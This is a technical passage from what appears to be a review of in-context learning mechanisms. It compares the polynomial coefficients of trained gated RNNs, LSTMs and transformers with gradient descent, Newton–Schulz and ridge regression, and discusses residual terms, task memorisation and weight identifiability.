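Zucchet and colleagues then tried a variant with side gating, in which the current token multiplies the state directly and the network does not need query neurons. This version came closer to attention. Only neurons with λ = 1 remained, and half of the input gate took x as input while the other half took y. The side gate used the same matrix as the x half, as an attention layer would use one matrix for both keys and queries.

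The comparison with attention used the matrix that each stored pair contributes and that the network then applies to the query. For attention, this matrix is y xᵀ, with a single 1. The trained network's matrix had a positive peak in the right place and a negative peak of the same size elsewhere. The negative peak only lowers the scores of wrong answers, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest. In a comparison of coefficients, however, it would count as a residual about as large as the reference.

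Their tentative explanation is that eight one-hot symbols fit into three neurons as binary patterns, so the network can save neurons at the expense of some harmless interference. They also suspect that such patterns make identification harder because they do not cover every direction of the input space. One-hot inputs cause a related problem for any coefficient test. On these inputs, x₁² always equals x₁ and x₁x₂ is always zero, so many polynomials agree on every possible input. Training therefore does not favor the reference polynomial over the others. The uniform inputs of the regression task avoid this problem.

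### LSTMs, GRUs and LRUs

Networks with sigmoid gates were a side question in the paper, but the results on them limit how far the main finding extends. Zucchet and colleagues tested LSTMs, GRUs and several versions of the linear recurrent unit (LRU), which has a linear recurrence followed by a sigmoid gate. Each network had one or two recurrent layers between a linear embedding and a linear readout, without layer normalisation, dropout or skip connections.

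A single LSTM layer can in principle compute linear attention if its activation functions stay in their nearly linear range. Its forget gate stays at 1, so the cell adds up its inputs. The input gate and the candidate state supply the value and the key, whose product enters the cell, and the output gate supplies the query. But LSTMs trained to imitate an attention layer did not find this solution, and did about as badly as GRUs, which cannot compute attention even with several layers. To form a product of two functions of the token, a GRU would have to use its update gate as one of the factors. That gate also controls how much of the old state is kept, so every new product would disturb the stored sum.

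Adding an input gate to the LRU, as in the construction, considerably improved its imitation. The simplified gated network also worked with a dense recurrence, in which each neuron can feed into every other. Separate decay factors for each neuron evidently help training, but the network can work without them.

The ranking changed on in-context regression. The test tasks had twice the variance of the training tasks, which puts the expected loss of one gradient step at 0.189. Given enough parameters, the nonlinear networks achieved a loss below this. GRUs, the architecture furthest from attention, did best. Among the LRU variants, however, those that imitated attention well were also good at regression, and the versions with an input gate did far better than the plain LRU.

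A network that achieves a lower loss than one optimal gradient step must be running a different algorithm, which is clear without comparing coefficients. Products in a single layer cannot achieve this, so the gain must come from the second layer, from the curvature of the sigmoids and tanhs, or from both. Least squares would bring the loss to zero, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Zucchet and colleagues suggest "some more sophisticated mechanism" but do not identify it. The GRU would be the most interesting network to investigate, but also one of the hardest, because it has no exact polynomial.

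### Later work

Independent replications of the coefficient comparison are hard to find, as are later papers that apply it to other networks. Related work has mostly used other methods. Sushma and colleagues compared parameters and found that the weights their state-space layer learned matched those of their gradient-descent construction. This check suits a layer with so much built-in structure, but it would not work for the gated network, where countless weight settings compute the same function.

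Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues extended their theoretical analysis of gated linear attention to several layers, which can implement a general class of weighted and projected gradient descent. These are candidate algorithms for deeper gated networks, but someone would still have to check whether training finds them.

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2025) rewrites Mamba, RWKV (another recent recurrent architecture) and other gated networks as a form of self-attention, so that explanation methods designed for attention can also work on them. Because the rewriting follows from the architecture and holds for random weights as well as trained ones, it cannot show which algorithm a particular network has learned.

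## What the residual terms mean

No trained network matches its reference polynomial to the last digit, so the test always leaves a list of discrepancies. Some of them point to a different algorithm, and others only to an optimiser that stopped too early. Four steps help to separate them:

1. Sort the discrepancies by monomial, degree and number of y factors.
2. Compare each one with its spread over several training runs. A cause that acts in every run gives the same sign and size each time, whereas noise does not.
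3. Convert it into an error in the output.
4. Run the network on inputs that should make the suspected term large.

### Counting labels and measuring output error

The most useful way to sort the residual terms is by their number of y factors. Ridge regression, least squares and gradient descent from zero with any number of steps are all linear in the labels, so each of their terms contains exactly one y.

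One can check this without extracting any coefficients. Multiply every label in a sequence by a number c and keep the inputs fixed. The output is then

f(c) = a₀ + a₁c + a₂c² + …,

where a₀ collects the terms without labels, a₁ those with one label, and so on. For a one-layer gated network the sum stops at c⁴, so five values of c determine every part. A quicker check is f(2) − 2f(1) + f(0), which is zero for any algorithm whose terms have at most one label.

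The quick check also works on networks that are not polynomials. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on least-squares problems and then made the labels ten times larger. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of about 10⁸, whereas the error of a procedure that is linear in the labels would grow by a factor of 100.

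Converting a coefficient into an output error requires knowing how the network combines tokens. Suppose the polynomial contains a stray term c·x₁². In the regression task of Zucchet et al., with 12 examples and a query, the typical (root-mean-square) error it adds to the prediction depends on where the two factors come from:

| Form of the term | Typical output error |
|---|---|
| (x₁²)_now | 1.3 c |
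| (Σ x₁) · x₁,now | 3.7 c |
| Σ x₁² | 13.4 c |
| (Σ x₁)² | 22.2 c |

If the whole residual norm of 0.00135 were in the last of these forms, the loss would rise by 0.5%. With the disputed value of 0.00635, it would rise by 10%, to about 0.105, but the measured loss is 0.0945. So even if the larger norm is correct, most of it must be in terms that affect the prediction less.

Tests on unusual inputs should compare the network's output with the reference polynomial's output, not with the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues note that linear attention can fail on regression problems that least squares handles well, and that every training sequence had the same input distribution. One gradient step fails in the same way. Its predictions average 81% of the correct answer on the training inputs, but 3.2 times the correct answer if all inputs are twice as large. A network that overshoots by this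 factor is behaving exactly like the gradient step.

### Patterns and their likely causes

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| All main coefficients off by one factor | Different step size, or decay that a larger multiplier offsets | Two-token test at several distances |
| Unequal squares, or mixed terms such as x₁x₂y₁ | Preconditioning | Change the covariance of the inputs |
| Terms without y | Nonzero starting weights | Set all labels to zero |
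| Degree five with one y | Curvature correction towards ridge regression | Compare with two gradient steps |
| Two or more y factors | Memorised training tasks | Double all labels |
| Many small terms | Unfinished training, or directions the training data never test | Train longer and compare runs |

**Unequal or mixed coefficients.** *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) writes the prediction of a linear attention layer as a sum of products, each of one entry of the query, one entry of Σ yx, and its own weight W_ij. Plain gradient descent makes the matrix W a multiple of the identity, and any other W is a preconditioner.

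The preconditioner can reflect the tasks as well as the inputs. A formula from Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, covers Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and a symmetric set of tasks with mean zero. If the task weights have variance s in some principal direction and the labels have average variance v, the coefficient for that direction is

s / ((n + 1)s + v).

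When n = 12, there is no noise, and the tasks vary equally in x₁ and x₂ but not in x₃, the coefficients are 0.067, 0.067 and 0. A missing x₃²y₁ term may therefore mean only that no training task used x₃.

Zhao warns that a preconditioner suited to the training covariance can be harmful under a different covariance. The Gaussian example with variances 2, ½ and ½ gave coefficients of 0.034, 0.105 and 0.105. With standard Gaussian task weights and inputs whose variances are all 1, a network with these coefficients has a mean squared error of 1.60, compared with 0.75 for the best plain step. Such inputs are therefore a good test for preconditioning.

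**Terms without y.** When all labels are zero, a gradient step from a starting weight of zero predicts zero. A step from a nonzero starting weight w₀ moves the initial prediction towards the zero labels. For w₀ = 0.5, η = 0.1, example inputs 1 and 2 and the query 3, the step changes the prediction from 1.5 to 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. With a constant bias towards some average task, the prediction would stay at 1.5 whatever the example inputs were.

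**Degree five with one y.** The matrix S is the curvature of the squared-error loss, meaning its second derivative. A second gradient step uses S to correct the first one, which adds terms with one label and four input factors. In the notation used so far, the corresponding term of Turnbull and Simon is

Σᵢⱼ yᵢ xᵢᵀ (xⱼxⱼᵀ − I) x_query,

for inputs of variance 1 and up to lower-degree corrections. It measures how far the inputs in this particular sequence depart from their average covariance. A one-layer gated network cannot produce it, so a degree-five term in such a network's extracted polynomial means that the extraction code has a bug.

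### The 0.8% excess

In the regression network of Zucchet and colleagues, the main coefficients exceeded the reference by 0.8 to 0.9%. This excess barely changes the loss, but it is far larger than the spread over seeds, so it must have a cause common to all seeds.

The residual terms cannot explain why the main coefficient differs from η*, because in this task they are uncorrelated with the main terms, so the best main coefficient is η* whatever the residual terms are. Weight decay on the gating matrices doesn't explain the difference either, because it would make the coefficients too small. Minibatch noise alone is also an unlikely explanation, because it should push different runs in different directions.

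One hypothesis that fits is that the memory neurons' decay factor λ is slightly below 1. The 12 examples are then between one and twelve steps old when the query arrives, with an average age of 6.5 steps. To keep the total size of the prediction right, the network has to increase its multiplier by a factor of about

1 + 6.5 (1 − λ).

An excess of 0.8% requires λ ≈ 0.9988, and 0.9% requires λ ≈ 0.9986. The first example would then count about 1.5% less than the last.

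The loss makes this plausible. If the coefficients are 0.0682 and λ = 0.9986, the expected loss is only 0.000002 above the optimum, because the larger multiplier offsets most of the decay. Moving λ closer to 1 would barely reduce the loss, and minibatch noise could easily hide the improvement. The parametrisation λ = exp(−exp(ν)) also never reaches exactly 1. Zucchet and colleagues mention exempting λ from weight decay only for the imitation experiment. If weight decay acted on ν in the regression experiment, it would have pulled λ further below 1.

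Another candidate is a part that the query never tests, such as a small amount of (Σ x²)·y_now. The two-token test can distinguish these explanations if the second token has y = 0. Its coefficient should be:

| Explanation | Tokens adjacent | Eleven zero tokens between them |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9986 | 0.0681 | 0.0671 |
| Part that the query never tests | 0.0676 | 0.0676 |
| Step size really too large | 0.0682 | 0.0682 |

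The differences are around 1%, which is easy to measure in a network without noise, and printing the decay factors would be easier still. Until someone does either, the decay explanation remains a guess, though it is the only one of the three that accounts for the coefficients being too large rather than too small.

### Products of labels and memorised tasks

Zucchet and colleagues drew a new W for every sequence. Many other experiments reuse a fixed pool of tasks, and a network can then do better on its training distribution by memorising the pool. Turnbull and Simon worked out which polynomial terms this memorisation produces.

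In their setting, each of T tasks is a vector β from a standard Gaussian distribution. Every training sequence uses one of these tasks, with L examples, inputs of variance 1/d and label noise of variance ε². Two different predictors are optimal, depending on what one asks for:

- For the training distribution, the best predictor is a weighted average of the T tasks, with more weight on those that fit the examples. This is the memorising solution.
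- For new tasks from the same Gaussian distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression. This is the generalising solution.

Training rewards only the first, yet models often learn something close to the second, and some later lose it again.

A pool of two tasks makes the difference visible. Let d = 1 and let the slopes be 1 and −1. With s = Σ yx, the memorising solution is

ŷ = tanh(s/ε²) · x_query.

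If s = ε², the tanh estimator gives a slope of 0.76. Doubling all the labels raises its estimate to only 0.96, because no slope exceeds 1, whereas ridge regression would double its estimate. The series for tanh a begins a − a³/3, so the next term after the gradient-descent-like s·x_query is in s³·x_query, which has three labels and degree seven.

Turnbull and Simon generalise this using the statistics of the pool. The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ is roughly proportional to the task β. A term that multiplies k copies of this sum by x_query has degree 2k + 1, and its correlation with the right answer, β·x_query, depends on the average over the pool of a product of k + 1 factors of β. Once we remove what lower-degree terms already explain, the new information is the cumulant of order k + 1. The first two cumulants are the mean and covariance, and later ones measure skewness, kurtosis (heavy or light tails) and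 so on. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants after the second are zero.

They prove that the cumulant of order ω first appears in full at degree 2ω − 1. Skewness therefore first appears in full at degree five, in terms with two labels, and kurtosis at degree seven, in terms with three. The two-slope pool is consistent with this, since it is symmetric and has zero skewness but nonzero kurtosis.

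Partial information about skewness can appear earlier, in the degree-three term (Σ y²)·x_query. If the slopes in a pool are −1, −1 and 2, large labels make the slope 2 more likely, so Σ y² helps to identify the task. A one-layer gated network can compute this term, which appears as x₁y₁² on a single token. Finding it does not prove that the network memorised a finite pool, because training on unlimited tasks from a skewed distribution would also produce it.

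### Generalising as a truncation of memorising

Without the higher-degree terms, what is left of the memorising solution is approximately

ŷ = μ̂·x_query + d/(L + d + 1) · (Σ yᵢxᵢ − (L/d) μ̂)·x_query,

where μ̂ is the average of the training tasks. If μ̂ = 0, this is exactly one gradient step from zero. Even the step size agrees, since the earlier formula for η* gives d/(L + d + 1) for Gaussian inputs of variance 1/d. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the generalising solution is approximately a degree-three truncation of the memorising one. A learner that picks up low-degree terms first will generalise on its way to memorising.

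"Approximately" matters here. Given the task β, the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ averages (L/d)β, so the degree-three term recovers on average a fraction

L/(L + d + 1)

of the true task. For L = 12 and d = 3 this is 75%. For d = 8, reaching 90% takes 81 examples. The degree-five curvature term adds another L(d + 1)/((L + d + 1)(L + d + 3)), which brings the total for L = 12 and d = 3 to 92%. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks able to learn features often acquire this term early when the tasks have little skewness, but they did not test it.

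Replacing the pool in the memorising solution with a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and covariance gives exactly ridge regression with that mean and covariance. This replacement truncates the cumulants instead of the polynomial, and it keeps all the one-label terms of higher degree.

Their "truncation" differs from expanding ridge regression in a series and dropping the higher terms, which gives the wrong coefficients because the dropped terms correlate with the ones that remain. In one of their examples, with d = 2, L = 6, and input and noise variances both 0.5, the series gives a cubic coefficient of 0.286, whereas the best degree-three predictor has 0.2. Someone who used the series as a reference would find a false mismatch in a perfectly trained network.

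### Kernels and transformers

The polynomial account comes from kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and does not learn features. Turnbull and Simon derived its preferred polynomials using approximations that they checked numerically but did not prove in general. They found that kernel regression learns the mean task first, then the degree-three term, and then the terms that correspond to memorisation.

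Exact kernel regression takes too much computation to run on enough sequences to observe memorisation. For d = 5, L = 7 and 16 tasks, its errors were measured with up to 50,000 sequences, and theory was used to extend the curve to 10¹² sequences. Memorisation was studied instead in random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks with a frozen first layer. With d = 4, L = 5 and eight tasks, the error on new tasks fell after 10⁵ to 10⁶ sequences, as the network learned the degree-three term. It rose again after about 10⁷ sequences, as two-label terms appeared. These networks approximated a kernel that is linear in the query and contains only even-degree terms in the examples, so part of the expected form was built in.

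A random-feature network generalised almost perfectly to new tasks after training on only four three-dimensional tasks whose mean was zero and whose variance was equal in all directions. It did not start to memorise within about 10⁹ sequences. The number of tasks evidently does not decide whether a network generalises.

The transformer experiment tested the same idea on networks that do learn features. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers with d = 8, L = 16 and noise variance 0.25. Every pool contained 256 tasks and had mean zero and the same covariance. To remove skewness, they built some pools from 128 vectors and their negatives, then adjusted the vectors to reduce the kurtosis.

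| Pool | Size of the fourth cumulant | When the transformer memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian draws | 5.2 to 5.7 | Earliest |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | 2.39 | Later |
| Symmetric, almost no kurtosis | At most 0.002 | Not within 300,000 steps |

All the transformers first approached ridge regression. The comparison between the last two pools is the cleanest, because the ordinary pool also has skewness. This comparison is good evidence that transformers memorise through the higher cumulants, as the kernel theory predicts.

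Turnbull and Simon measured errors, not coefficients, so their results are not evidence that the transformers contained the predicted polynomial terms. The transformers were certainly not close to a degree-three polynomial while they generalised. In this setting, one optimal gradient step has a mean squared error of about 2.9 on new tasks, excluding label noise, while ridge regression has less than 0.3. A transformer that comes near ridge regression must therefore compute much more than the degree-three term. A simple next experiment would be to double the labels, which should nearly double a transformer's predictions while it generalises. Its response to the labels should become nonlinear as it memorises.

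### Directions that training never tests

Some changes to the coefficients don't affect the network's output on any training sequence. These are the changes δ with δᵀGδ = 0, where G is the matrix of average products of monomials. For example, if every input had x₃ = x₁, training would determine only the sum of the coefficients on x₁²y₁ and x₃²y₁, and the initial weights would influence how the network divides that sum between them. Training may also have left some combinations of the associative-recall network's coefficients undetermined.

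In the regression task, the zero label at the query creates a large gap of this kind. Of the 207 monomials outside the reference for the first output, 172 contain a y. The network could form all 172 with a y from the current token without affecting the loss. Weight decay would remove little, because with the published learning rates the usual implementation shrinks an unneeded weight by only about 1.5% over the whole run. Yet the residual norm is small, so training probably removed these terms earlier, while the decay factors were still between 0 and 1 and every stored label affected the prediction.

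Comparing runs helps to identify residual terms in untested directions. The coefficient in such a direction depends on the initial weights, so its sign should vary from run to run and it should hardly change with further training. Computing the residual norm for each run before averaging preserves these terms, whereas averaging the coefficients first would cancel them.

The training data can also test a direction so weakly that a coefficient error along it adds almost nothing to the training error. Liu and colleagues trained two three-layer polynomial networks, a gated convolutional network and linear attention, to output the gradient of a least-squares loss. Both reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic. Liu and colleagues then ran gradient descent with the networks' outputs in place of the gradient. The convolutional network still worked well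 on larger regression targets, but with linear attention the iterations diverged once the targets were more than about four times as large as in training.

Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may come from the polynomials' degrees. Three gated convolutional layers have degree at most 8, while three layers of linear attention have degree up to 27. If every factor of a monomial grows fourfold, a degree-8 term grows by a factor of 65,536 and a degree-27 term by nearly 2 × 10¹⁶. A high-degree residual could therefore be negligible on the training range and dominate the output just outside it. Extracting the coefficients would show whether this is the cause.

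### How small a residual has to be

The same study shows how much of a residual can come from the optimiser. When gated convolutional networks were trained in the ordinary way to solve least squares directly, their error fell only to about 10⁻⁵. On the simpler gradient task, where the network could represent the target almost exactly, Liu and colleagues traced the plateau to minibatch noise, which made gradients from different batches disagree in direction near the solution. They adjusted the learning rate according to how closely the gradients agreed, and averaged successive optimiser updates. The averaging alone reduced the error by a factor of up to 100,000.

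This may explain why the regression network matched its reference much less closely than the imitation network matched its teacher. Gradient noise vanishes as the imitation network approaches its solution, because a perfect imitator makes no error on any sequence. But even a perfect one-step regressor has a loss of 0.0946, so its weights keep changing from batch to batch. A residual of around 1% is therefore unsurprising with batches of 64 sequences. If noise is the cause, larger batches or a longer period at a low learning rate should shrink the residual, whereas a term that belongs to the learned algorithm should remain.

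No single threshold separates a match from a mismatch. The linear attention network shows that a small training error is not enough, and requiring coefficients accurate to 10⁻⁷ would reject almost every network trained in the ordinary way. It is more useful to compare the residual with the distance from the reference algorithm to the nearest alternative. The regression network is about 1.5% from the uniform-input gradient step, if the smaller residual norm is correct, and the Gaussian-input step is 7.5% from the uniform-input step, so the match is close enough to choose between those two. A gradient step with λ = 0.9986 has single-token coefficients within 1% of the reference. Excluding that alternative would require a residual several times smaller or a test that uses more than one token.

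## What a match shows about the mechanism

Someone who says that a network "runs gradient descent" may mean any of three things:

- On a sample of test sequences, its outputs agree with those of gradient descent.
- It computes the same function, so the outputs agree on every possible sequence.
- It follows the same procedure and reaches its output through the same intermediate results.

If the network and the known algorithm have equal coefficients over the whole sequence, they compute the same function, because a polynomial's coefficients fix its value at every input. But two quite different procedures can have identical coefficients, so a match doesn't prove that the network follows the algorithm's procedure.

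### Gradient descent and the Newton–Schulz iteration

The Newton–Schulz iteration approximates the inverse of a matrix without dividing. Given an estimate M of S⁻¹, it computes a better one as 2M − MSM. Multiplying B = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ by the final estimate gives an approximate least-squares matrix. Starting from M₀ = ηI, two steps give

M₁ = 2ηI − η²S,
M₂ = 2M₁ − M₁SM₁ = η(4I − 6ηS + 4η²S² − η³S³).

Gradient descent from zero repeats W ← W + η(B − WS). After four steps,

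W₄ = ηB [I + (I − ηS) + (I − ηS)² + (I − ηS)³] = ηB (4I − 6ηS + 4η²S² − η³S³).

Each gradient-descent matrix can be written as W = BM, with error I − MS. A gradient step multiplies this error by I − ηS, while a Newton–Schulz step squares it, so k Newton–Schulz steps always give the same result as 2ᵏ gradient steps. For k = 2, this means W₄ = BM₂, and the two methods' predictions are the same degree-nine polynomial, with identical coefficients, for any number of examples.

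In the small example, with data points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.1, B is 10 and S is 5. Gradient descent goes through the slopes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The Newton–Schulz estimates 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1875, multiplied by B, give 1, 1.5 and 1.875. Both methods predict 5.625 for the query 3, but only gradient descent computes the slope 1.75. Gradient descent also needs the labels at every step, while Newton–Schulz needs them only at the end.

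A network can compute even a single gradient step in two ways, and both give the same coefficients. It can add up the products yᵢxᵢᵀ and then multiply the sum by the query, or it can compare each example with the query and then add up the labels, weighted by the results. A gated network whose neurons all have λ = 0 or λ = 1 has to use the stored sum, because it doesn't keep the individual examples. We know this from its architecture and decay factors, not from the coefficients.

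### Evidence from the layers of a transformer

The final output cannot distinguish these procedures, so one has to look at intermediate results. Fu, Chen and colleagues did this for deep softmax transformers in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They argue that the layers behave like a second-order method, which uses the curvature S to correct its steps. Their main example is Newton–Schulz.

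They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on up to 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. Then they froze it and trained a separate linear readout for each layer to get a prediction from that layer. They matched each layer to the number of Newton–Schulz or gradient steps that gave the most similar prediction errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton–Schulz steps. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. This fits the identity above, because three Newton–Schulz steps multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by eight.

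A second experiment used inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others. Each sequence had new random directions, so no fixed preconditioner could have helped gradient descent much. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer did about as well as 21 Newton–Schulz steps. This is good evidence that the transformer does not take one plain or preconditioned gradient step per layer.

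The match doesn't single out Newton–Schulz. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, showed the same linear trend, and Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method. The readouts also leave some doubt, since they measure the prediction a linear map can extract from a layer, which later layers may not use.

(Fu and colleagues start the iteration from αS instead of ηI. It then equals 2ᵏ steps of a gradient descent that multiplies each gradient by αS, so the ambiguity remains. Anyone who wants the reference polynomial should recompute it, because the printed expansion doesn't follow from the recursion. The first step should be 2αS − α²S³, without the printed factor of 4 on the second term.)

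Von Oswald and colleagues found something similar in linear attention. Their trained two-layer network, which applied the same layer twice, did better than two plain gradient steps. It matched a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also multiplies the inputs by I − γS. For d = 1, two such layers multiply B by

η₁ + η₂(1 − η₁S)(1 − γS)².

This contains S³, so the prediction has degree nine, the same as after four plain gradient steps. Equating one layer with one gradient step can therefore understate what the layers compute. For five layers with separate weights, GD++ had ten additional parameters to tune. A match after that much tuning is weaker evidence than a match with a step size fixed in advance.

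### Which rivals the test could have rejected

A match is only informative if a mismatch was possible. The one-layer gated network cannot exceed degree four, so it could not have implemented two gradient steps, ridge regression, least squares or one Newton–Schulz step from ηI. The regression match is therefore no evidence against any of them. One gradient step is also the optimum for the closely related attention layer and, by the earlier sign argument, for the gated network. Any such network that trains well must therefore end up close to one gradient step, at least on the inputs used to compute the training loss.

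The loss further limits the possible step sizes, even before the coefficients are extracted. If a network's expected loss is at most 0.0002 above the minimum of 0.0946, a step size shared by all examples can differ from the optimal value by at most 0.0015, or 2.2%.

This makes the match less informative than one would expect from 210 coefficients. Training removes the 35 unwanted terms without a label because they would add errors at the query. The most informative part of the match is that the 172 unwanted coefficients with a label are small. The label at the query is zero, so these coefficients could have been large without affecting the loss. The test could also have detected unfinished training or a decaying memory with a compensating multiplier.

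The associative-recall network shows that the comparison can fail in practice. It had the same architecture but learned a method with terms that linear attention lacks.

A more demanding regression experiment would be to predict the new coefficients before changing the training distribution. A network trained on 24 examples instead of 12 should have main coefficients of 0.0373, and one trained on inputs with unequal variances should have unequal coefficients. Correct predictions would support the general claim that training finds the best polynomial the architecture can express, and "the network learned gradient descent" would be a special case of that claim. Two layers of linear attention would be even better to test, because polynomials of degree nine can express several rival algorithms.

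### Three names for one formula

The formula η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀx_query can also be interpreted as what neuroscientists call a Hebbian memory, which strengthens the connection between two units when they are active together. Each example adds yᵢxᵢᵀ to the stored matrix, and the query retrieves the outputs associated with similar inputs. Zucchet and colleagues note this resemblance and speculate that brain circuits with a long memory, such as those in the prefrontal cortex, may hold associations in their activity in a similar way.

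In statistical terms, the mechanism is a kernel regressor like the one He and colleagues found in softmax attention, but it measures similarity with the plain inner product. In the small example, the two examples have similarities 3 and 6 to the query, so the prediction is 0.1 × (2·3 + 4·6) = 3. Unlike the weights in an ordinary kernel regressor, these weights can be negative and need not add up to one.

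Gradient descent differs from both because it corrects errors. In the first step from zero, the error on each example equals its label, so the difference appears only when the procedure is repeated. An attention layer with a skip connection, which adds the layer's output to its input, can replace every label with the remaining error. In the small example, the first pass produces a slope of 1 and turns the labels 2 and 4 into 1 and 2. The second pass adds 0.5, for a total of 1.5, exactly as two gradient steps would. A memory that stored the original labels again would reach 2.

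Von Oswald and colleagues applied their trained layer repeatedly, although training had applied it only once. When both used a damping factor of 0.75, the layer and gradient descent reduced the loss identically. So for that layer, "gradient descent" describes more than the formula for a single prediction. The gated recurrent network has no skip connection, so there is no equally natural way to repeat its step. The three names are equally accurate for that single step.

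### Why the function is worth knowing

A match is still useful because, for many purposes, the function a network computes matters more than the procedure it uses. Knowing the function lets us predict what the network will do on untested data, which agreement on a sample does not allow by itself.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a model that can represent every function on a finite set is trained on all points but one. The model can be right on every training point and wrong on the remaining one. The paper's second example is a linear transformer that estimates regression coefficients. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional inputs and infinitely many examples, its first estimate is −v times the input variance times the true slope, where v is a trained weight. If the input variance is 2 in every training sequence, v = −½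 always gives the correct slope.

Least squares also gives the correct slope every time, so no test on such data can distinguish it from the transformer. But on inputs with variance 4, the transformer returns twice the true slope, while least squares is still correct. We can predict this failure from the weight without seeing the new data. Xue and colleagues also show which weights make their transformer run gradient descent on every dataset. Training it with more repeated passes shifts the set of available solutions towards these weights, and performance on new distributions can improve while the training loss stays at zero.

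We can make similar predictions about the regression network of Zucchet and colleagues. If it computes one gradient step with η = 0.0676 and does not forget, its outputs will average 6.8 times the correct answer when it is given 100 examples instead of 12. Someone who had seen only good test results on short sequences might well expect more examples to help.

The predictions are less reliable far from the training data, where high-degree residual terms outgrow the main ones, so one should state a range of inputs along with the residual.

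### When a function determines its weights

Different settings of the gated network's weights can produce the same function, so knowing the function may not reveal the procedure. One can reorder the neurons, rescale the two factors of a gate while keeping their product the same, or mix the query neurons by a matrix P and undo the mixing with its inverse. For example, two query neurons that hold x₁ and x₂ can instead hold x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ if the output stage recovers x₁ as half their sum and x₂ as half their difference.

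Memory neurons allow less mixing, because each can only store sums of a product of two linear functions. One neuron can store y₁x₁ + y₁x₂ because it factors into y₁(x₁ + x₂), but storing y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ takes two neurons because it does not factor.

"The same procedure" has no precise meaning until someone decides which changes count as differences. Few people would say that rescaling a network changes its procedure. Replacing the product xy by ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)² is a less obvious case, and replacing four gradient steps by two Newton–Schulz steps is surely a real difference.

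**Linear attention** has much less freedom. Henry and colleagues combine the key and query matrices into one attention matrix, A = W_KᵀW_Q. They prove that, for sequences of at least two tokens, the function of a single layer fixes A and W_V, apart from a factor that can move between them. There are two exceptions. If the function is zero, either matrix can be zero and the other arbitrary. If both matrices have rank one, keys and values can also swap roles. This happens in the regression task with scalar x and y, where the layer stores the same sum of yx whether it uses x as the key and y as the value or the reverse. With three-dimensional x and y, both matrices have rank three, so this swap is impossible. The function still doesn't fix the key and query matrices individually, since one can multiply the keys by an invertible matrix and undo this in the queries.

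For deep linear attention, Henry and colleagues prove that the weights computing a typical function can differ only by the corresponding changes within layers and by transformations of one layer's output that the next layer undoes. Within a fixed architecture, the function may therefore nearly determine the procedure. The gradient–Newton identity doesn't contradict this, because with one step per layer the two procedures need different numbers of layers. But the theorem covers single-head networks without skip connections, and constructions that run several gradient steps use skip connections to carry the examples forward. The theorem also excludes special weights, such as combined attention matrices of rank one, which networks with unused capacity may have.

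**Polynomial multilayer perceptrons** are closer to the gated network. If the activation function is a sufficiently high power, the network's function determines typical weights up to permutation and rescaling. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) uses this known result. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) proves that only finitely many essentially different weight settings give a deep polynomial network's function if the same is true for every pair of successive layers.

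The newest results are in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues study networks without biases whose activation functions are typical polynomials of high degree. In these networks, permuting neurons is the only way to change the weights without changing the function, unless a neuron is inactive or has the same incoming weights as another. They have proved this for one hidden layer and for deep networks whose activation degrees grow from layer to layer. The general case depends on a conjecture.

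The proof compares neurons. If two networks compute the same function, the difference between their outputs is a sum of neuron outputs that equals zero. If the outputs of different neurons are linearly independent, such a sum can vanish only when every neuron in one network has an exact partner in the other. High degrees guarantee this independence, but squares do not have it:

(u + v)² + (u − v)² = 2u² + 2v².

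Here two neurons on the left together compute the same function as two different neurons on the right. The products in a gated network are differences of squares, so they have the same problem. Kohn and colleagues show that, for one hidden layer of m neurons, degree 7m² is enough to avoid this problem. The imitation network of Zucchet and colleagues had 13 output-gating neurons left, which gives a degree of 1,183, but their gating has degree two. The bound is probably far above the smallest degree that works, but degree two is certainly too low.

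A one-layer gated network has few enough parts that one can inspect its procedure directly, but deeper networks need other methods. The decay factors and neuron polynomials show what the one-layer network stores, and the matrix K shows which stored quantities it multiplies.

### Other ways to test the procedure

Von Oswald and colleagues compared their single attention layer with gradient descent on 10,000 new tasks, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. They measured how far the two differed in their predictions and in their sensitivities, which are the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query. For a layer that is linear in the query, the sensitivity is the weight vector it has in effect learned from the examples. The two agreed very closely. One of the measures, the cosine between the sensitivities, can't reveal a difference in step size, because gradient steps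 with η = 0.05 and η = 0.1 point in the same direction, but the size of the difference can. Both measures cover only the sampled sequences, and they acknowledge that the underlying algorithms could differ despite such agreement.

They therefore also averaged the trained weights with those of their construction, after correcting for scale, and the averaged layer had the same loss. This check is sensible for a single attention layer because the function it computes nearly determines its weights. The check would be misleading for a gated network, where one neuron may compute (x)(y) and its counterpart (−x)(−y). The two products are equal, but averaging the neurons' weights gives zero. The simple scale correction already failed to prevent a higher loss with five attention layers.

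Two methods can have similar average errors and still behave differently. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM whose error was similar to that of five Newton–Schulz steps. When retested on examples it had already received, the LSTM was more accurate on recent ones than on early ones, whereas Newton–Schulz treated both alike. The LSTM was closer to online gradient descent.

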